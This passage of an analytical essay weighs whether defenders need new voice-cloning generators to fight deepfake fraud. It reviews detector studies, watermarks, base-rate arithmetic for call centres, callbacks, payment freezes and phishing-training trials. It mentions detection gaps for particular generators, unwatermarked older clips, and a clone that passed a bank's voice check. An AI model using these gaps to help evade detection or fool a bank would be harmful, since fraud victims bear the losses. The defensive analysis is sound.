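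Zellers and colleagues used their results to argue for release. They estimated that an attacker could collect the data for $10,000 and train the largest Grover for $25,000, and they warned that keeping generators private would leave "little recourse" against attacks. They had already given the models to researchers and planned to release them publicly.

Another of their experiments suggests that sharing articles would have helped considerably. A detector trained on 16 to 256 articles from the largest generator did little better than guessing. Adding articles from a smaller Grover raised its accuracy to about 78%, and replacing those with more from the largest one eventually raised it to about 92%. But articles alone would not have given everyone that accuracy, because the BERT and GPT-2 detectors also trained on 5,000 of them and were less accurate. The results therefore support giving detection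 researchers, but not everyone, access to the model.

### Voicebox and its vocoder

In 2023, Meta announced Voicebox, a speech generator that could imitate a voice from a two-second sample. The company withheld the model and code because of the risk of misuse, but said it had built a "highly effective classifier" that could tell Voicebox's output from authentic speech.

In *Voicebox*, Le, Vyas and colleagues removed 30%, 50% or 90% of the speech sounds in each recording and had their model fill the gap. They then trained a small neural network to tell the results from the original recordings, and it classified every test recording correctly.

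In a harder comparison, the team passed genuine speech through Voicebox's vocoder without using Voicebox to generate any of it. The classifier distinguished these copies from Voicebox's output with 90.7% accuracy when Voicebox had generated 90% of the recording, 80.9% at 50% and 70.4% at 30%. Le and colleagues concluded that the earlier perfect score most likely came from traces of the vocoder. They attributed the lower figures partly to averaging scores over a whole recording, which dilutes the effect of a short fake passage.

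The vocoder was adapted from HiFi-GAN, a published design. A defender without a voice-cloning system could therefore have learned to spot many of the same traces by passing real speech through HiFi-GAN, much as Wang and Yamagishi made their training data. *Exposing AI-Synthesized Human Voices Using Neural Vocoder Artifacts* (2023) uses this kind of data to train a detector that must also identify which vocoder made each clip, so that it concentrates on those traces.

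Le and colleagues did not test their classifier on any other company's generator, so a bank cannot infer from the perfect score how well it would detect calls made with other software. Meta still describes the model and code as withheld on its Voicebox page. Meta (2023) later released a public demo of a successor, Audiobox, but had withdrawn it by February 2026.

### The ElevenLabs classifier

ElevenLabs sells its generator, so it has a more direct interest in tracing misuse. When it launched its AI Speech Classifier, it reported accuracy of over 99% on unmodified audio, over 90% after compression or added reverb, and less after heavier processing.

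Barrington, Barua and colleagues (2023), in *Single and Multi-Speaker Cloned Voice Detection*, tested ElevenLabs' classifier on 50 real clips and 50 from ElevenLabs, and it classified all of them correctly. But it misclassified audio from Uberduck, another commercial service, and from WaveFake, a research dataset. ElevenLabs offers the tool only for detecting its own audio, so these errors fall outside its intended use. They still make it less useful to a bank, which seldom knows what service a fraudster used.

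ElevenLabs now calls its *AI Speech Classifier* a legacy tool that works only on older speech models. In 2025, the company had already warned on the tool's page that it did not reliably classify audio from Eleven v3, then a new model. The company was still offering the classifier in November 2026, on a page that also advertised Eleven v4.

In its documentation, ElevenLabs reports that its *Audio detector* has 99% precision and 80% recall on unmodified ElevenLabs audio, meaning that 99% of the clips it flags come from ElevenLabs, but it misses one in five ElevenLabs clips. Huang and colleagues, working outside the company, built a detector that caught 86.30% of the ElevenLabs clips in their test. The clips and thresholds were different, so this doesn't show that the outside detector was better. Still, if making the generator gave a decisive advantage, the company's own tool should have had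 a clear lead. ElevenLabs may have found its newer models too hard to classify, or it may have chosen to focus on watermarking, which it now recommends instead.

The maker of a generator has up to three advantages in detecting its output: unlimited labelled samples, knowledge of the model's internals, and the ability to add a watermark. These advantages differ in how much they help detect output from other companies' generators and in how easily the maker can share them.

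### Labelled samples

A maker's customers can generate labelled samples too. Barrington and colleagues used ElevenLabs to make 13,077 clips in the voice of one audiobook reader. They used an open speaker-recognition model to convert each clip into 192 numbers, then trained a simple classifier on them. Its EER on ElevenLabs clips was 0.0%. When they added noise, compression or both to three-quarters of the recordings, the EER rose to 4.9%. The test clips came from the same sources as the training clips, which makes the task easier than screening real calls. Still, ordinary customer access was enough to build a good detector for this generator.

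Samples from one generator are less useful for detecting fakes from others. The experiments on generator variety showed that adding more fakes from the same source soon stops improving detection, so a maker's unlimited supply is less of an advantage than it seems. Customers can't get samples from unreleased models, but a maker could give recordings to detection companies before each release.

ASVspoof 5, a public detection contest, shows how sharing can work on a larger scale. Contributors from 14 universities and research institutes supplied data for it (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024, *ASVspoof 5*). One group of contributors built generators to make fakes for the training set. The organisers trained stand-in detectors on those fakes, and a second group tuned its generators to fool the stand-ins. Entrants received recordings from eight kinds of attack for training and eight more for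 development. The organisers used another 16 for the final test.

The organisers' two baseline detectors had equal error rates above 29%. The best entry using only the contest's data reached 8.61%, and the best entry allowed outside data and pre-trained models reached 2.59%. Entrants worked from recordings and did not need the contributors' tuned generators. *RAT* (2026) cites an entry from Reality Defender, so at least one company took part.

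The test was somewhat easier than it sounds, because at least seven of the 16 final attacks were built on attacks from the development set. At the threshold the organisers had set in advance, the winning open entry would have accepted every fake as real, because its scores were on the wrong scale. Rescaling could fix this, but a bank would have to do it before relying on the detector.

ASVspoof 5 still needed generators. Its contributors trained several and learned something about evasion by tuning them against detectors. But the 54 participants who submitted results could all work from the same shared fakes. If each team had tuned its own generators, many more people would have had systems designed to evade detection, with no obvious gain in protection.

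### Access to the model's internals

Grover is the best evidence that a model's internals can help detect its output, because its detector started from the generator's weights. The Voicebox classifier learned only from recordings, without using Voicebox's weights, so an outside team with the same recordings could have trained the same network.

Knowing the internals of one generator helps detect another's output only when the two have something in common, such as a vocoder design in speech generators. A maker can share this part of its advantage by telling detector builders which vocoder it uses or giving them a copy. This is much safer than releasing the whole generator, since a vocoder alone cannot clone a voice.

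A detector like Grover's is harder to share, because publishing its weights might reveal much of the generator. The maker could run the detector as an online service or let selected researchers work with the model under supervision. Meta moved towards the second option when it invited researchers and academic institutions to apply for grants to study safety with Audiobox.

### Watermarks

A watermark is a hidden pattern that software adds to a recording and can find later. Adding one during generation requires control of the generator, so the ability to do so is the one advantage that an outside detector builder cannot get from samples.

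ElevenLabs began using SynthID, Google DeepMind's watermark, in June 2026. According to Fletcher's *Detecting audio generated by ElevenLabs with SynthID*, people cannot hear the watermark, and it survives trimming, speed changes and conversion to another file type. The company started with text-to-speech from free users and planned to cover all its subscriptions and audio products during July, according to *Is my audio being watermarked right now?* Its detector looks for a watermark first and uses the old classifier if it finds none. Audio from before June 2026 has no watermark, so an Eleven v3 clip from 2025 may well escape both checks.

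Watermark checks also often don't work across companies. ElevenLabs generally doesn't mark audio from third-party models on its platform, and it says its detector cannot read the SynthID marks that Google, NVIDIA and OpenAI apply, even though the underlying technology is the same. OpenAI extended SynthID to supported audio in July 2026 and lets the public check files, as it announced in *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). But its *Content provenance* documentation says the check "isn't a general-purpose AI detector". A bank with a suspicious recording may therefore have to try each company's tool, and if none finds a mark, the recording could still be fake.

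Companies could close part of this gap by letting others read their marks. In *SynthID Detector*, Google announced a step toward this, a partnership with the verification company GetReal Security. Google (2026) acknowledges that watermarking works at scale only if more companies mark their own output. IT Brief New Zealand reports that Google is launching a service that detects synthetic media from other widely used systems as well as its own, which suggests that Google doesn't expect watermarks on its own output to be enough for business customers.

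Companies that already sell generators have a good reason to watermark the audio their products generate. Watermarking doesn't give a defender a similar reason to build a new generator, because the watermark would identify only the defender's own recordings, and fraudsters would be using other generators.

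## How much protection does detection give?

A defender who builds a generator to improve a detector can claim only as much benefit as the detector delivers. Academic test scores are a poor guide to that benefit. Some detectors with nearly perfect scores have done little better than guessing on fakes from the internet, and when very few callers use cloned voices, most of the alarms from even a good detector are false. Other defences don't analyse the sound of the voice, so they need no generator, but they don't work against every kind of fake.

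### Detectors on fakes from the internet

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on media that people had flagged as possibly fake during 2024, so the team did not have to make any fakes. Much of the media came through TrueMedia.org, a non-profit checking service for journalists and fact-checkers that later opened to the public, and the team added posts that X users had marked as suspicious. The collection contains 56.5 hours of audio, 45 hours of video and 1,975 images, from 88 websites and in 52 languages. People tend to submit media they can't judge for themselves, so both the fakes and the real items are probably harder than average to classify.

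Three freely available audio detectors had each scored an AUC of at least 0.99 on ASVspoof 2019. On the new collection they scored 0.43, 0.53 and 0.58, an average fall of 48%. The detector that scored 0.58, from a follow-up to Wang and Yamagishi's work on vocoded speech, labelled every clip fake. AUC fell by an average of 50% for video detectors and 45% for image detectors.

Training on similar material helped a great deal. When Chandra and colleagues trained the audio detectors further on 60% of the collection and tested them on the rest, the detectors' EERs fell from between 43% and 55% to between 15% and 21%. The best of them classified 86% of clips correctly, compared with 89% for the best of eight commercial audio detectors, from companies that had not seen the test data. Chandra and colleagues suspect that the commercial detectors did better mostly because of well-chosen training data,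 which is another reason to collect circulating fakes. But they acknowledge that a hand-labelled collection like theirs is too small for large-scale training, so developers still need synthetic datasets.

They report that no commercial detector matched human forensic analysts, whose accuracy they put at 90% or more but did not measure. The head of the labelling team rechecked about a tenth of the labels and disagreed with fewer than 10% of those, but two analysts can agree and both be wrong. The audio labels also favour the commercial detectors. When the analysts could not trace a recording to its source, they labelled it fake only if it had audible signs of fakery and at least two commercial detectors had flagged it. The gap between analysts and commercial detectors is therefore uncertain, but the free detectors' performance fell much too far for labelling errors to explain.

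Newer video detectors have a similar problem. For *DF26* (2026), Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues made 2,420 synthetic clips of a single person speaking, using seven recent generators, and matched them with 271 real clips. They tested nine detectors on the clips, all trained on FaceForensics++, a 2019 collection of manipulated faces. The best had an AUC of 0.697. Another, which had scored 0.943 on a benchmark of face swaps and talking heads, scored 0.498 on these clips. The clips are silent, so they provide no evidence about voices.

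The team also showed clips to about 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, who recognised 52.6% of the fakes and wrongly called 24% of the real clips fake. As with voices, the fakes that convinced people were not necessarily the hardest to detect automatically. When LTX 2.3 animated the first frame of a real video, people called the result fake 25.2% of the time, hardly more often than they did for real clips, yet three of the detectors had AUCs of about 0.80 to 0.84 on these clips. People caught 76.5% of Grok Imagine's fakes, but no detector had an AUC above 0.665 on them.

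Old training data caused much of the failure. Shykula and colleagues retrained the best detector on one category of clips, which included 71 fakes from HunyuanVideo 1.5, a generator that anyone can download. The detector's AUC rose from 0.665 to 0.968 on Grok Imagine and from 0.766 to 0.956 on Google's Veo 3.1, although it had trained on neither. Part of this gain may come from something all the team's fakes share, such as how the team prepared the clips. Retraining on a second open generator barely changed the average score, and retraining on a third lowered it. It is hard to know in advance which generator will help, so a defender would do well to try several.

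### What a benchmark score measures

In *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?*, Pagon, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked how much of a good score depends on specialised knowledge of fakes. They trained a very simple classifier on the output of general-purpose models, which had learned from unlabelled data and were left unchanged. On audio, the classifier had an equal error rate of 4.78% on ASVspoof 2019, close to the 4.04% of the best single system they list from the original contest. Its AUC was 0.885 on a video benchmark, against 0.898 for the best specialised detector, and 0.797 on images, against 0.830.

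They conclude that these benchmarks mainly reward a general grasp of speech, images or video, and may not reflect realistic threats. The first claim is well supported, but the second doesn't follow from it. General models may be a good basis for detection, as Huang and colleagues' results also suggest, and a simple detector that works is still useful.

Pagon and colleagues' results for individual generators are more useful to a bank. They trained the audio classifier on ASVspoof 2019 and tested it on fakes from 84 English-language generators. On average it caught 88.8% of each generator's fakes, with a range from 100% for several generators to 39.2% for DeepGram. It did better on generators whose output was closer to the fakes in the training data than to real speech. A benchmark can therefore produce a high average by including many generators similar to those in the detector's training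 data. A bank would still miss most clones made with DeepGram. The test contained no real speech, so they could not measure false alarms, which are a larger problem for a bank than missed clones.

### A million phone calls

Suppose a call centre takes 1,000,000 calls, of which 100 use cloned voices. A detector with an equal error rate of 2% catches 98 of the clones. It also flags 2% of the 999,900 real callers, which is 19,998 people. Of its 20,096 alarms, 98 are correct, or about one in 205.

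Lin and colleagues measured an EER of about 2% for the commercial detectors from Resemble AI and Hiya. With their best training set, Yi and colleagues measured an average EER of 13% on unfamiliar recordings. The table also includes the best commercial audio detector in Chandra and colleagues' test, which caught 84% of the fakes. Judging from its other scores, it wrongly flagged roughly 7% of the real recordings.

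| Detector | Clones caught | Real callers flagged | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% EER | 98 | 19,998 | 1 in 205 |
| 13% EER | 87 | 129,987 | 1 in 1,495 |
| Best commercial detector on 2024 fakes | 84 | about 70,000 | about 1 in 800 |

A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more clones. BitMind's video detector, for example, caught only 24% of circulating fakes when its threshold allowed a 1% false-alarm rate.

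The share of alarms that are correct depends heavily on how common clones are. If 10,000 of the million calls were clones, about one in three of the 2% detector's alarms would be correct. Detection is therefore much more useful for checking recordings that someone already has reason to suspect than for screening every customer.

By the same arithmetic, cutting the EER from 2% to 1% would catch one more clone in a million calls and spare 9,999 real customers a false alarm. Most of the benefit would be fewer interruptions for honest callers. A company that wants to build a generator to get this improvement should be able to explain why more fakes would achieve it when more recordings of real customers would not.

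A second check makes the alarms more reliable. Suppose the bank runs every flagged call through another detector, also with a 2% error rate, and the two make mistakes independently. Both would flag about 96 clones and 400 real callers, so roughly one alarm in five would be right. With two detectors that each have a 13% error rate, both would flag about 76 clones and 16,900 real callers, so about one alarm in 224 would be right. In practice the gain would be smaller, because a bad phone line or an unfamiliar generator is likely to mislead both detectors.

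Calling the customer back on a known number is a better second check, since its errors have little to do with how the voice sounds. The bank would have to make 20,096 of these calls with the 2% detector and 130,074 with the 13% detector. But it could instead choose whom to call back by what they request. Suppose 20,000 of the million callers want to send money to a new account. Calling them all back would take about as much work as following up the 2% detector's alarms. If the fraudsters all want such payments, these calls would also catch the two clones that the detector missed. The detector would still add some protection for requests that the rule doesn't cover, and it could help staff decide which calls to check first, but that is a much smaller benefit than catching 98 clones that would otherwise have succeeded.

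### Are researchers working on the right fakes?

Raza (2026) argues in *The Deepfakes We Missed* that researchers prepared for faked videos of politicians while most of the harm came from elsewhere. Raza sorted 389 papers on detection methods from 2017 to 2025 by the threat they addressed. Of these, 276 (71%) dealt with videos of public figures and 111 with audio, almost all of it recorded in advance. One dealt with fake intimate images of people the maker knows, one with fakes spread through messaging apps, and none with real-time streams such as phone calls.

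These counts are only roughly reliable. A program sorted the papers by keywords in their titles and abstracts, and nobody checked a sample by hand. Raza calculates that if every low-confidence label had wrongly favoured public figures, their share would fall to about half. The public-figure category also includes work on datasets of paid actors, and a detector of swapped faces may work just as well on private people. The sample contains little from security conferences, where some of the missing work is likely to appear. The count of zero for real-time detection is certainly too low for the whole field, since Chandra and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Mittal, Hegde and Memon on detecting real-time video fakes.

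A shortage of research on detection in live calls would weaken the case for building voice generators. A bank's detector has to reach a decision from compressed audio while the caller is still talking, and a good score on complete recordings doesn't show that it can. Raza notes that phone companies and police hold the recordings of real scam calls, so researchers struggle to get them. A defender could reasonably respond by staging calls with volunteers and existing cloning tools. The research lacks phone lines, natural conversation and time pressure, which a more faithful voice wouldn't provide.

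Raza's evidence on harm is weaker than the evidence on research. The figures for intimate imagery do show a serious problem. In South Korea in 2024, fake sexual images affected more than 500 schools. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that tracks child abuse material, assessed 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 the year before. But a 260-fold rise from such a small base is little evidence of the long-term trend, and comparing it with the growth in research papers is not very informative either. The foundation's count also does not show how many of the videos were made by victims' peers.

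For voice clones, Raza relies largely on complaints to the FBI and describes scam calls as the fastest-growing deepfake harm by financial loss. The FBI's 2025 figures give this only limited support. The FBI attributed nearly $893 million of losses to AI, across 22,364 complaints. According to PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025*, investment fraud accounted for $632 million of that, while calls that used a cloned voice to fake a relative's emergency accounted for just over $5 million. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports a further $30 million for business email fraud that involved AI-written messages or cloned voices. The emergency calls and business email fraud together make up about 4% of the AI total, though cloned voices may also have played a part in other categories.

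It is also unclear how Raza measured growth. Raza says the FBI has flagged such cases since 2022, but HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* describes the 2025 report as the first in the series to include a section on AI.

The true losses could be much higher, because the FBI counts a complaint as AI-related only when the person complaining mentions AI, and many victims never complain. Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026) surveyed 5,173 American adults and estimates total scam losses in 2025 at $68 billion. Respondents said 12% of the scams involved AI or a deepfake, but they may have missed some convincing fakes and blamed AI for some calls that a human made. None of these figures measures how much voice-clone fraud a perfect detector would prevent.

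A detector would prevent little of the harm from fake intimate images. The victim already knows the picture is fake, and it can humiliate her even if everyone who sees it knows too. Raza says victims need workable recourse and platforms that can intervene before images spread. One existing tool, StopNCII.org, finds copies of images that victims report by matching their digital fingerprints, which doesn't require anyone to build a generator.

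### Defences that need no generator

Calling the supposed speaker directly is the simplest way to expose a voice clone. *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026) describes the case of Deborah Del Mastro, a Californian who heard what sounded like her daughter crying for help. A man then kept her on the phone for five hours while she wired $5,400 to Mexico. When she later called her daughter, she learned that her daughter had been at work all day. Calling her in the first minute would have exposed the scam just as well, but the man had ordered Del Mastro not to speak and kept her too frightened to call.

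A company can make callbacks compulsory, so that they don't depend on an employee's suspicions. In 2024, a finance worker at the engineering firm Arup suspected a phishing attempt, then joined a video call with fakes of his colleagues and paid out about $25.6 million. A rule requiring a call to the chief financial officer before any large transfer would probably have stopped the payment, however realistic the video was. The rule would fail if staff ignored it, or if the fraudster had taken over the executive's phone number, an attack known as SIM swapping. SIM swapping seems fairly rare. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) lists 971 complaints about it, compared with 24,768 about business email fraud.

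Families can agree on a safe word. Kimberly Hyun, who studies how voices persuade people, recommended this to Arshad because a familiar voice makes listeners less wary. A safe word is free and works even when the relative can't be reached by phone. But her reasoning comes from research on persuasion, and she cites no trial in which families with a safe word lost less money. A frightened parent may forget to ask for it or accept an excuse from the caller. Banks and families have good reason to try measures this cheap, even though they may sometimes fail.

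Payment controls have documented results. When a victim reports a fraudulent transfer quickly, the FBI can ask the banks involved to freeze the money. In 2025 it did so in 3,900 cases involving $1.16 billion, and the banks froze $679 million, or 58%. These controls work whether the fraudster used a clone, an email or an ordinary voice. They can also stop later thefts. In March 2025, a bank froze an account that had received money from a fraud in Missouri. The next month a city government in Oregon sent more than $6 million to the same account. The receiving bank questioned the transfer, and the sending bank recalled $6 million.

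The 58% comes from cases where the FBI began the process, so it overstates a typical victim's chances. The frozen money was only about 3% of the nearly $21 billion in losses reported to the FBI that year. In Gallup's survey, victims recovered nothing in two-thirds of scams. Few of these cases probably involved a voice clone, so the figures show what payment controls can do about fraud in general. Still, the share of money frozen is a more concrete measure of protection than an equal error rate, which doesn't measure whether anyone stopped a payment.

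A bank can also stop accepting a customer's voice as proof of identity. That removes the automated voice check a clone could pass, and with it the need for a detector to protect that check. This benefit follows from the design, but measuring its size would require a trial, because fraudsters may switch to attacking whatever replaces the voice check. Codes sent by text, for instance, are vulnerable to SIM swapping. A clone could still persuade a human agent, so the bank would need to tell its staff not to treat a familiar voice as evidence of identity.

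Provenance records are the least useful of these defences against scam calls. They are signed histories that show which device or program made a file and how people later edited it. A news agency could use them to prove that it filmed an interview. But as Raza points out, a live phone call has no signature for the listener to check, and messaging apps often damage or remove the marks on files people send. A missing record is weak evidence of fakery while most genuine recordings also lack one.

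Defenders have several substitutes for detection when a caller claims to be a known person. Calling back and payment controls are the best supported, although nobody has compared them with a detector on the same set of calls made with cloned voices. A builder who says that customers will be unprotected without a better detector should have to show which frauds would get past both callbacks and payment controls.

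### Strangers, recordings and courts

A defender can fairly reply that many fakes don't claim to come from anyone the listener can call. An employer interviewing a new candidate by video has no trusted number to call and no agreed safe word. PPC Land reports that the FBI describes applicants who disguised their voices or faces in online interviews. A safe word can't verify a leaked recording either, and the person in it may have a reason to lie when a journalist asks about it.

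Detection helps these people more than it helps the call centre. They already have grounds for suspicion, so fakes make up a larger share of what they check, and a journalist usually has more time. If half the recordings a newsroom checks are fake, 98% of the alarms from a detector with a 2% EER are correct. With a 13% EER, 87% are correct, so an alarm is a useful lead but not enough to publish on alone.

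However, strangers can also scam people without synthetic speech. Gallup found that scammers most often posed as technical support workers (19%) and bank employees (15%). A caller posing as an unnamed support worker doesn't need to sound like a particular person, so he can use his own voice, which even a perfect deepfake detector would correctly classify as real.

Investigators also have more ways to check a recording than the reply suggests. Chandra and colleagues' analysts searched for original footage and checked the reports of professional fact-checkers. Raza says that reporting and a subpoena identified the source of the fake Biden calls in New Hampshire, and that fact-checkers used context to question a recording of a Slovak politician that appeared just before the 2023 election. But these methods take time, and the Slovak recording came out during the legal pause in campaigning, when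 a reliable detector could have helped most.

Courts have the most difficulty finding a substitute for detection. Suppose the prosecution plays a recording of a threat, and the defendant says it is a clone. Calling him back to check is pointless, there may be no provenance record, and witnesses may be unable to tell his voice from a good copy. Other evidence, such as phone records, might settle the matter. If it doesn't, the court has to judge the recording itself, and a detector's average error rate won't be enough, because a detector can catch all of one generator's fakes and only 39% of another's.

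An expert could deal with this by cloning the defendant's voice with several tools and measuring how often the detector catches the clones in similar audio. She would also need genuine recordings of him to measure false alarms. This is a good defensive reason to make high-fidelity clones of a particular person, but it doesn't require a new generator. Someone who forged a recording in 2024 could only have used tools that existed then, so building a more capable system afterwards would do little to help the court decide whether that recording is genuine.

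## Do security tests and staff training need convincing clones?

Defenders also make voice clones to test whether people and security systems will accept them, and to train employees to deal with them. These uses make a better case for realism than training detectors does, because detectors can learn from unconvincing fakes, but a clone that fools nobody is a poor test of a bank's defences. Whether they justify building new systems depends on how much testers can do with tools already on sale, or without a clone.

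### A reporter's clone calls home

When Reality Defender cloned Del Valle's voice for The Verge, she tried the clone on her family. She speaks Spanish with her parents, but there was very little public audio of her speaking it, so the company used nine seconds of speech and years of her online posts. Her father noticed a problem almost at once and told her it "sounded like a robot". The company had much more material for an English version, but it didn't fool her brother.

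The call took place in difficult conditions. Del Valle's parents were abroad, having lunch with friends, and the phone connection was bad. The software kept talking during silences, and having to reply in real time lowered its sound quality. When it had longer to generate a monologue from *Waiting for Godot*, she thought it sounded almost exactly like her.

The two calls show that a live clone made in April 2026 could fail with close relatives. A scammer might still have succeeded by playing a short prepared clip of a daughter crying and then doing the talking himself, which Del Valle couldn't bring herself to try on her parents.

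Del Valle called family the toughest test and guessed that the clone would probably be good enough for colleagues or a bank. She considered calling her bank but decided against it because she didn't want to lock herself out of her account or commit fraud. A notice on AI Foundation's website presents the clone as a demonstration of how convincing such tools are, although the clone failed on both calls.

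### What strangers can hear

Clones are much more convincing to listeners who don't know the speaker. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) used ElevenLabs' instant cloning service to copy the voices of 220 people and played the results to 604 listeners. About half the listeners heard two clips at a time and judged whether the same person was speaking, without knowing that some clips were synthetic. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same person, the median listener answered "same person" 83.3% of the time. The figure was 100% for two real clips of one person and 11.1% for two people with similar voices.

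The remaining listeners heard single clips and judged whether each was real. They correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real clips, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They did better on longer clips and on unscripted speech, so a clone may be easier to detect in a long conversation than in a short voicemail.

Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, used the same service to clone 40 speakers' voices from about four minutes of speech each. Fifty listeners judged 58% of the clones and 62% of the real voices to be human. With 50 new listeners, the figures were 70% and 72%. The team had removed breaths and background noise from all the clips, which may have narrowed the gap by making the real voices sound less natural.

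Good clones also made listeners doubt real speech. In a study by Lavan and colleagues, listeners labelled 81% of the real recordings human when the other voices were generic AI voices, which were easier to recognise as AI. They labelled only 62% of the same recordings human when the other voices were clones.

Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, may have found the same effect on a larger scale. They ran an online game in which 1,768 people judged fakes from 138 existing generators. Players recognised 71.2% of the fakes, about the same as in a 2021 version of the game, but their accuracy on real clips fell from 72.7% to 64.1%. The two versions used different recordings, which could explain some of the fall, and Müller is affiliated with Resemble AI, which sells a detector. The result still matters for staff training, because employees who learn to suspect every voice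 will flag more fakes without getting better at telling fake voices from real ones.

All these researchers used generators that they could already buy or download, and one team didn't need a clone. In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) played 22 people the openings of 16 scam calls, half read by humans and half by stock voices from the speech service Play.ht. The listeners were right only 37.5% of the time, worse than guessing. Because the study used only two human readers and two synthetic voices, the score may reflect those four voices more than AI speech in general.

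### Voice checks at banks

Automated voice checks have failed too. According to Reality Defender's *Press Kit* (2025), a Wall Street Journal reporter's clone, made with a tool that cost $5 a month, got past Chase's voice-recognition system in April 2023. Reality Defender has a commercial reason to publicise this, but one success is enough to prove that a voice check can accept a clone, though not how often. If the attempt had failed, it would have proved much less, because another tool or a better recording might have worked.

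More than two years later, some banks were still using such checks. RegTech Analyst's *AI security firm Adaptive bags $55m in Series A* quotes Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which has used its Voice Engine cloning model to warn policymakers. In July 2025, he called accepting a voiceprint as authentication "a crazy thing to still be doing". Banks that kept the check after 2023 had already been shown a clone good enough to fool it. But a bank that has since improved its system has a reason to test it again, on its own accounts and with the tools that fraudsters now use.

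### Simulated calls for staff

Adaptive Security, founded in 2024, sells exercises in which employees receive fake calls, messages and videos. Its software can imitate a client's executives, support staff and other people, according to SiliconANGLE (2025), and a dashboard shows the security team how employees responded. Biometric Update reports that the company raised $81 million in a round that included OpenAI's startup fund and the chipmaker NVIDIA. Sands and Mailman, who work for Citi Ventures, another of its investors, write in *Investing in Adaptive Security to safeguard against deepfakes and new threats* that it has more than 500 customers. Two other training companies, KnowBe4 and Keepnet, also sell simulated scam calls.

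Adaptive Security argues that simulations make employees decide "under the same psychological pressure attackers exploit". This is plausible, since agreeing with a callback rule is easier than applying it while the boss waits on the line. But in its own guide to training scenarios, the company writes that spotting fakes by their appearance "cannot carry the burden alone", and it advises employees to pause and verify the request through a separate channel.

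Listening experiments support that advice. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, gave 30 people about 12 minutes of practice with recordings labelled human or AI. Their brains began to respond differently to the two kinds of voice, but they barely got better at telling them apart. In Müller and Choong's game, accuracy rose from 67% in the first five rounds to 71% after 15 rounds, then levelled off at around 20 rounds. Some of that rise may reflect weaker players giving up.

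If the aim is to practise verification, the voice must still be good enough that employees don't dismiss it at once. A clumsy clone could even do harm by teaching them that fakes sound robotic. Existing cloning services can probably meet this standard, and a human caller can often replace the clone. Keepnet, for example, also runs tests in which its own staff phone a client's help desk, according to Help Net Security's *Keepnet contributes voice and SMS phishing data to the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026).

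An executive could even make the test call himself. Employees are supposed to verify an urgent payment request whoever seems to be making it, so his real voice tests them at least as well as a clone would. He could call a finance team of ten but not thousands of employees, so a clone would mainly help a company test more people.

### Does practice reduce mistakes?

No published trial appears to have tested whether simulated deepfake calls make employees less likely to fall for a later one. Sellers instead cite a figure from Verizon's annual report on data breaches. *KnowBe4 combats voice-based threats with simulated vishing*, in Technology Decisions, relays the claim in KnowBe4's product announcement that employees are 40% more likely to fall for phone-based tests than for email ones. The median failure rates were 2% for phone and 1.4% for email. The phone rate combines calls with text messages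 and, as Keepnet acknowledges, comes from only 35 campaigns. Neither rate measures whether employees learn from the tests.

The best indirect evidence comes from email. Phishing is the use of deceptive messages to get people to reveal passwords or open harmful links, and many employers send their staff fake phishing emails as practice. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, studied more than 19,500 employees of a Californian healthcare provider over eight months. They randomly assigned each person to one of four kinds of training or a control group. Anyone in a training group who clicked a link in a fake email saw a lesson, while people in the control group saw only an error page.

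Training lowered the average failure rate by only about two percentage points. Failure rates depended far more on the choice of email, ranging from 1% or 2% for some emails to about 30% for others. The effect of training was weak partly because only people who clicked saw the lesson, typically about a tenth of recipients. More than half of the lessons lasted under ten seconds. People who completed an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to click on a later email, but they may have been more careful to begin with. Ho and colleagues also cite an experiment in which training worked no better than emails warning of consequences for future failures. If most of the benefit comes from being reminded, a company can send reminders without cloning anybody.

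Practice can also backfire. Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, analysed 17 campaigns of fake emails among 19,341 university employees. They estimate that clicking on one and seeing the lesson made a person 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points more likely to click on the next. They suspect a harmless failure emboldens some people. The effect largely disappeared when the lesson appealed to emotion or mental shortcuts, or explicitly asked employees to report suspicious emails. Everyone who clicked saw some lesson, so the study can't separate the effect of the lesson from that of the click.

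A more favourable study, *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025), followed staff at 20 organisations through a year of monthly tests. It measured progress from a January baseline, but the emails changed during the year. Failure rates varied widely between emails in Ho's experiment, so a fall in the rate over time could mean that the later emails were easier to spot.

These results may not carry over to phone calls. The North Carolina Department of Information Technology (2026) quotes the security firm Mandiant as saying that a live caller can steer the conversation, whereas email phishing relies more on volume. An employee on the phone has less time to think, so practice might help more than it does with email. A trainer can also explain the exercise before the employee hangs up, which avoids the problem of people closing the lesson within seconds. But pressure may make people forget what they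 practised. *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024) tested an AI voice caller on recruited participants, and 20 of the 60 in the last group gave away sensitive information despite an explicit warning about such calls.

A company with enough staff could answer much of this question by running its own experiment. It could randomly assign employees to receive a written reminder of the callback rule, a practice call from a human tester or a practice call from a clone, then see who verifies a surprise request three months later. The case for cloning would depend on how much better the clone group did than the group with human callers. A seller who compares people before and after training, without a control group, can't show that difference.

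### Whose consent does an exercise need?

The employer who commissions a simulated call gives permission for it, but the call also affects the executive whose voice the software copies and the employee who believes the call is real. Del Valle's experiment raised the same problem on a small scale, because she had agreed to the cloning but her father hadn't agreed to the call.

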